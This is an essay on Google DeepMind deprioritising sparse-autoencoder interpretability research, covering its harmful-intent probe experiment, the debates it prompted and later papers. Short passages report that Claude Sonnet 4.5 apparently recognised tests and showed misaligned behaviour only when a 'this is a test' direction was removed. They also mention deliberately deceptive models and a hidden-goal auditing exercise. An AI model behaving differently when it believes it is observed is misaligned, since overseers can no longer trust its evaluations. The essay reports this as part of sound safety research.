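In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had been its main line of research. Unlike Redwood when it left interpretability, the team published the disappointing experiments and the reasons for its decision. At the time, some of the company's scientists were complaining about stricter publication rules, and many other groups were still building on sparse autoencoders.

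### What sparse autoencoders were for

A language model stores information about the text it processes in long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. A single number tends to respond to several unrelated things, so looking at the numbers one by one explains little. A popular hypothesis is that the model has more concepts than numbers, so it represents each concept as a pattern across the whole list, called a direction, and adds together the few directions that apply to the current text.

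An SAE tries to undo this addition. It learns a large stock of directions, often tens of thousands, and approximates the activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a direction and each z measures how active that component is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises the SAE for using many components at once, so almost all the z's are zero for any given text. Some components match a concept that people recognise, such as one that Anthropic found for the Golden Gate Bridge.

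Many researchers hoped SAEs would give them a complete and accurate list of the concepts a model uses. Such a list would let them check a model for deception without guessing what form it would take. Anthropic first showed the method working on a tiny model in 2023. Within about a year, researchers had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and other groups were designing new kinds of SAE, publishing large collections of them and building benchmarks to compare them.

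Nobody has a verified list of the concepts inside a language model, so most teams relied on reconstruction accuracy as a substitute measure.

### The harmful-intent experiment

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs are useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious problems such as detecting deception, they should already make some practical task easier. They chose recognising prompts in which a user wants help to do harm, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training).

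The usual tool for this is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and labels the prompt harmful if the total is above a threshold. Because a linear probe uses every activation, it can pick up accidental features of the training examples, such as their punctuation, and then fail on prompts written differently. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE components to avoid this problem, since it would have to rely on a handful of meaningful concepts.

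The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from a different distribution. The test prompts came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some of the prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. All the activations came from Gemma 2, an openly available Google model.

| Probe | On the training data | On unfamiliar prompts |
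|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE component | Could not fit the data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE components | Fitted the data | Worse than the linear probe |

The scores measure how often a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected SAE probes to do worse than the linear probe on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data. Instead, the SAE probes fell further behind on unfamiliar data.

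Smith and colleagues then tested whether the training data was at fault rather than the method. They had trained their original SAEs on general text, which might have left out concepts specific to conversations with a chatbot. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Its score on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with an SAE trained further on chat data. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means ranking one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000, so the SAEs were discarding information that the task needed.

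SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could score well by looking for question marks. The team noticed this because one of the best-performing SAE components responded to question marks. Cleaning the data probably helped the linear probe too, and Smith and colleagues pointed out that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

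Their summary is somewhat harsher than their results. It describes the SAE probes as "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar prompts, while the results section reports that only a small gap generally remained once a probe used five or more components. Both descriptions can be accurate when the competing method is nearly perfect, but someone who read only the summary would probably expect a larger gap.

### The decision, and Sam Marks's objection

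The team stopped prioritizing research on improving SAEs, at least for the time being. It planned to compare models before and after training, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. It also speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. It did not call them useless, and said it might return to them if somebody made progress on their main flaws.

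Smith and colleagues gave several possible causes for the result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Or they might represent accidental features of the data just as well as meaningful ones, so limiting a probe to a few components would not favor the meaningful ones. The team guessed that several of these were true.

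Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe using a few of them might still generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That was worth knowing, but the result was evidence about interpretability in general more than about SAEs.

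Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision had never rested on this experiment alone. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, including some to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers had also found defects in the method, such as concepts it missed and components that didn't respond when they should have. The successes were few and mostly looked contrived to him. He admitted it was awkward to announce an overall change of mind alongside one experiment that was only part of the reason. He also maintained that people care about the concept of harmful intent, so a method that can't isolate it has a problem whatever the explanation.

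Marks accepted much of this evidence but drew a different lesson from some of it. He argued that researchers should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole when an SAE does worse than a simple method that doesn't depend on understanding the model, such as a linear probe used purely as a classifier. Arthur Conmy, another author of the post, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general.

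A member of the team wrote that SAEs now looked to them like other tools for sorting unlabelled data, useful for a first look but inconsistent. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way. But he conceded that many people had been counting on SAEs to produce a complete and accurate list of concepts, and that those people probably did need to change their views a lot.

This discussion depended on the detail in the post. Marks could make his objection because he knew how the team had built its probes, and in particular that nobody had chosen the components by their meaning. He then proposed a fairer test, in which people would read descriptions of the components and choose which ones a probe may use. Another reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict what the model would do next, such as refuse a request, since the model might represent harm differently from the researchers'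 labels. Anyone can run either test on the same model, whereas MIRI's readers could do nothing similar in 2020.

### A wider test with some of the same authors

Smith and colleagues cited similar results from other groups, including the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, which appeared in February 2025 and was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Kantamneni's team asked whether a practitioner who picks whichever ordinary method does best on a validation set would get better final results by adding SAE probes to the options.

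With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options would have slightly lowered average performance. The practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but a method can look best on the validation data partly by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested conditions that ought to favour SAEs, such as very few examples or very unequal numbers of positive and negative ones, and found no meaningful improvement. On eight datasets where the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than a linear probe.

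They also tried a test similar to the one Marks later proposed. For each of three tasks, they had an AI model rank eight SAE components by relevance. On two tasks, a probe using only the most relevant component did better on unfamiliar data than one using all eight, by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, all eight seemed to be necessary. This gives Marks's idea a little support, but three tasks are very few, and the gains were over another SAE probe rather than a linear one.

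The paper is not fully independent of DeepMind's post, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both. Their preference for certain tasks or comparisons could have influenced both results. Smith and colleagues also cited a finding by Apollo Research, a separate organisation, that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### The second account

In the March post, the Google DeepMind team explained why it had lost confidence in SAEs but said little about why it had spent so long on them. It returned to that question in December 2025, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made "significant tactical errors" and progressed much more slowly than it could have. The team had joined the work because SAEs might make any activation readable, but six months after Anthropic's first big paper on the method, it had learned little about whether they would.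 It had been improving reconstruction scores without knowing what score would be good enough.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave that same week, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he himself had learned much in the first half of 2024. Things improved when the team stopped asking whether it was on the way to fully decomposing the model and started asking what it could do with the technique it had.

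The DeepMind team now recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal and trying the simplest methods first. For open-ended exploration, it aims to check after about two weeks whether the work is making progress. Its favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers calculated a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, though a year earlier the DeepMind team would have predicted that they would make such a job easier.

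Some readers disagreed with the new approach. One doubted that anyone can foresee the use of an important breakthrough, and asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin being forced to consider only plans that would produce results within ten years. The team agreed that undirected curiosity might produce the biggest discoveries and said its members disagreed about how much of it to support. It also raised the objection that it was simply giving up, and answered "Maybe?", because it had dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network.

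### Where the method stands

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) gave researchers more reason to distrust the usual ways of scoring SAEs. Because the true directions in a real model's activations aren't known, the team first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and checked how many each SAE found. In the more realistic of two versions, all four types of SAE tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth found 43%.

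They then trained SAEs on real language models while forcing each direction to stay close to a random starting point. These constrained SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on how easy their components were to interpret (0.87 against 0.90), how well the components picked out a given concept (0.69 against 0.72), and how well they worked for editing a model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72).

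However, the "close to random" restriction was loose. It let each direction move about 37 degrees from its starting point, in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An SAE could therefore learn a good deal without breaking the rule. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAEs still picked out concepts about as well as normal ones, but one type accounted for only 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and another edited facts noticeably less well. So trained SAEs do learn something, but the standard scores are poor at detecting it. Korznikov and colleagues described their paper as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The paper also supports the DeepMind team's view that they had learned little from pursuing better reconstruction.

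Defenders of SAEs now mostly make a narrower claim. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, and that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. Google DeepMind agrees. Researchers working with its team were studying why models make things up when they came across SAE components that indicated whether a model had information about a person or place. Strengthening or weakening those components could make the model invent an answer or decline to give one.

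Anthropic still uses the method and its relatives. Its researchers have built cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's computation across several layers instead of its activations at one point, and used them to show that models sometimes plan ahead. The DeepMind team says the Anthropic group that audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses learned components alongside simpler tools. DeepMind hasn't abandoned SAEs either. Three weeks after the team's December essay, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the open collection of SAEs that the team had used in its experiment.

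As of early 2026, the evidence favours starting with a linear probe or a simple subtraction when a researcher knows which concept to look for. There are exceptions, such as a study that found SAEs better at detecting personal information, though not when all the data was in English. It is still unclear whether SAEs are the best tool for finding things researchers don't already know to look for, because simple methods have begun to catch up there too. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged others to find it. SAEs helped, but Marks, who worked on the exercise, later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also done well. Finding the true and complete list of a model's concepts looks much less likely than it did in 2023, though nobody has shown it to be impossible.

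### A critic who wrote his predictions down

Stephen Casper had complained about the lack of comparisons with simpler methods ten months before DeepMind's post. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions, each with a probability, about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. The paper came out on 21 May, and Casper scored it the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

He judged that the paper had done the first three things on his list and none of the other seven. One of the seven was to find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as rival methods could. For each achievement to which he had given a probability p, the paper earned 1 − p points if it succeeded and lost p points if it didn't. It scored −0.74. Under this rule the score equals the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so

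3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

Casper had expected between three and four achievements, and the paper delivered three. That small shortfall alone does not justify his suspicion that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's interpretability work better than practical safety did. The specific achievements that were missing gave him stronger evidence. He praised the experiments but thought the paper offered hand-picked examples instead of the fair comparisons with other methods that he wanted.

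Some readers thought Casper was too hard on Anthropic. He had blamed its publicity for the investment firm a16z's claim that interpretability was a solved problem, but one reader pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had clearly said it was not. Casper called such points basically fair. Another reader thought it was important to know whether SAEs worked on large models at all, which outsiders could not have found out for themselves.

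Traders on the prediction site Manifold later bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten things within a year. The market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, resolved to "no" in June 2025. Traders staked only a small amount of play money, so the result is more informative than the odds.

Casper could show that Anthropic had not reported the comparisons he wanted. He had set his standard before he saw the paper, which protected him from the accusation that he had changed it afterward. But he couldn't tell whether Anthropic's researchers had never tried the comparisons or had tried and failed, because the published paper would look the same either way. Only a team that had run such comparisons could report that SAEs did worse. In their December essay, the DeepMind researchers listed Casper among the people who had made many of their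 points earlier.

### The five tests

The March post and the December essay together come close to a full post-mortem. They state the original aim, though only in hindsight, and Nanda separates the ambitious version of it from the weaker one that survives. They report the outcome clearly, mostly in numbers. They also describe what the team changed, including how long it explores an idea before checking it.

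The team offered several explanations for the failure of the SAE probes but didn't say how likely it thought each one was. That matters to anyone deciding whether to build a better SAE, since the effort would be wasted if harmful intent is the wrong kind of concept for an SAE to capture. The team was more definite that it had been wrong to measure progress by reconstruction, but it didn't explain why it kept doing so through the first half of 2024, when others were already asking for comparisons with simpler methods. Redwood's follow-up had a similar gap.

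Other researchers can check most of the technical claims. The model and the original SAEs are public, and the post names the jailbreaks and most of the datasets, although one dataset was internal to Google. Neither document reports how much staff time or computing power the work took, which is an odd omission when the field is deciding whether it has over-invested.

### Why the team may have published

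The DeepMind team explained itself voluntarily. It hadn't withdrawn a claim, and it could have moved on to new subjects without many outsiders asking why. Several things may have made candour easier, but a single case can't show which mattered.

The informal format probably made publishing easier. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat its contents like a colleague's remarks "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". Google DeepMind copied the idea in its first update in 2024, which it described as a mix of early findings, replications and negative results that it would not "stake [its] reputation on". In that update, the DeepMind team tested a suggestion from Anthropic for reviving SAE components that had stopped responding to anything. The suggestion worked less well than the existing remedy until the team adjusted it. A finding that small would hardly justify a paper,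 but it could save another team some effort. But nobody had to admit that a programme had failed, so the format's success with small corrections doesn't prove that it encourages large ones.

The March post certainly took little effort to prepare. Its authors left reminders to themselves in the text, including a "TODO" where a link should have been. When a reader questioned one of the technical results, an author replied that the team would probably have checked it more carefully if it were continuing with SAEs, but had thought releasing the result was better than withholding it. Ending the programme may have made publication easier, because the authors no longer needed each result to support a later paper.

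The post also didn't make the DeepMind team look like unusually poor judges, because DeepMind hadn't invented SAEs and other groups had reported similar disappointments. By contrast, the programme MIRI abandoned was its own. Nanda had already given a public talk in 2024 assessing the evidence on SAEs, including their biggest problems.

The researchers also had good news to report. The simple probe worked so well that they expected it to be useful for cheap monitoring of advanced AI systems, which a company can welcome. They ran the experiment on an openly available model, so the results did not reflect badly on Google's main product. A team whose every method had failed would have found the post harder to write, and perhaps harder to get permission to publish.

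The team included senior people, among them Nanda and Rohin Shah, whose careers could survive a negative result. A LessWrong curator later promoted the post, praising its negative results and its careful account of how the team had changed its mind. This praise came after publication, so it could not have prompted the post, though the team may have expected a similar response.

The frankest self-criticism appeared in the long, carefully argued December essay, which more than a dozen people had commented on, rather than in the earlier, informal March post. This suggests that informality was not the main thing that made candour possible. By December the team had a new approach that it believed was already working better. People may find it easier to call their old strategy a mistake once they have a new one to recommend. If so, researchers who stop without knowing what to do next will be the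 least likely to explain why.
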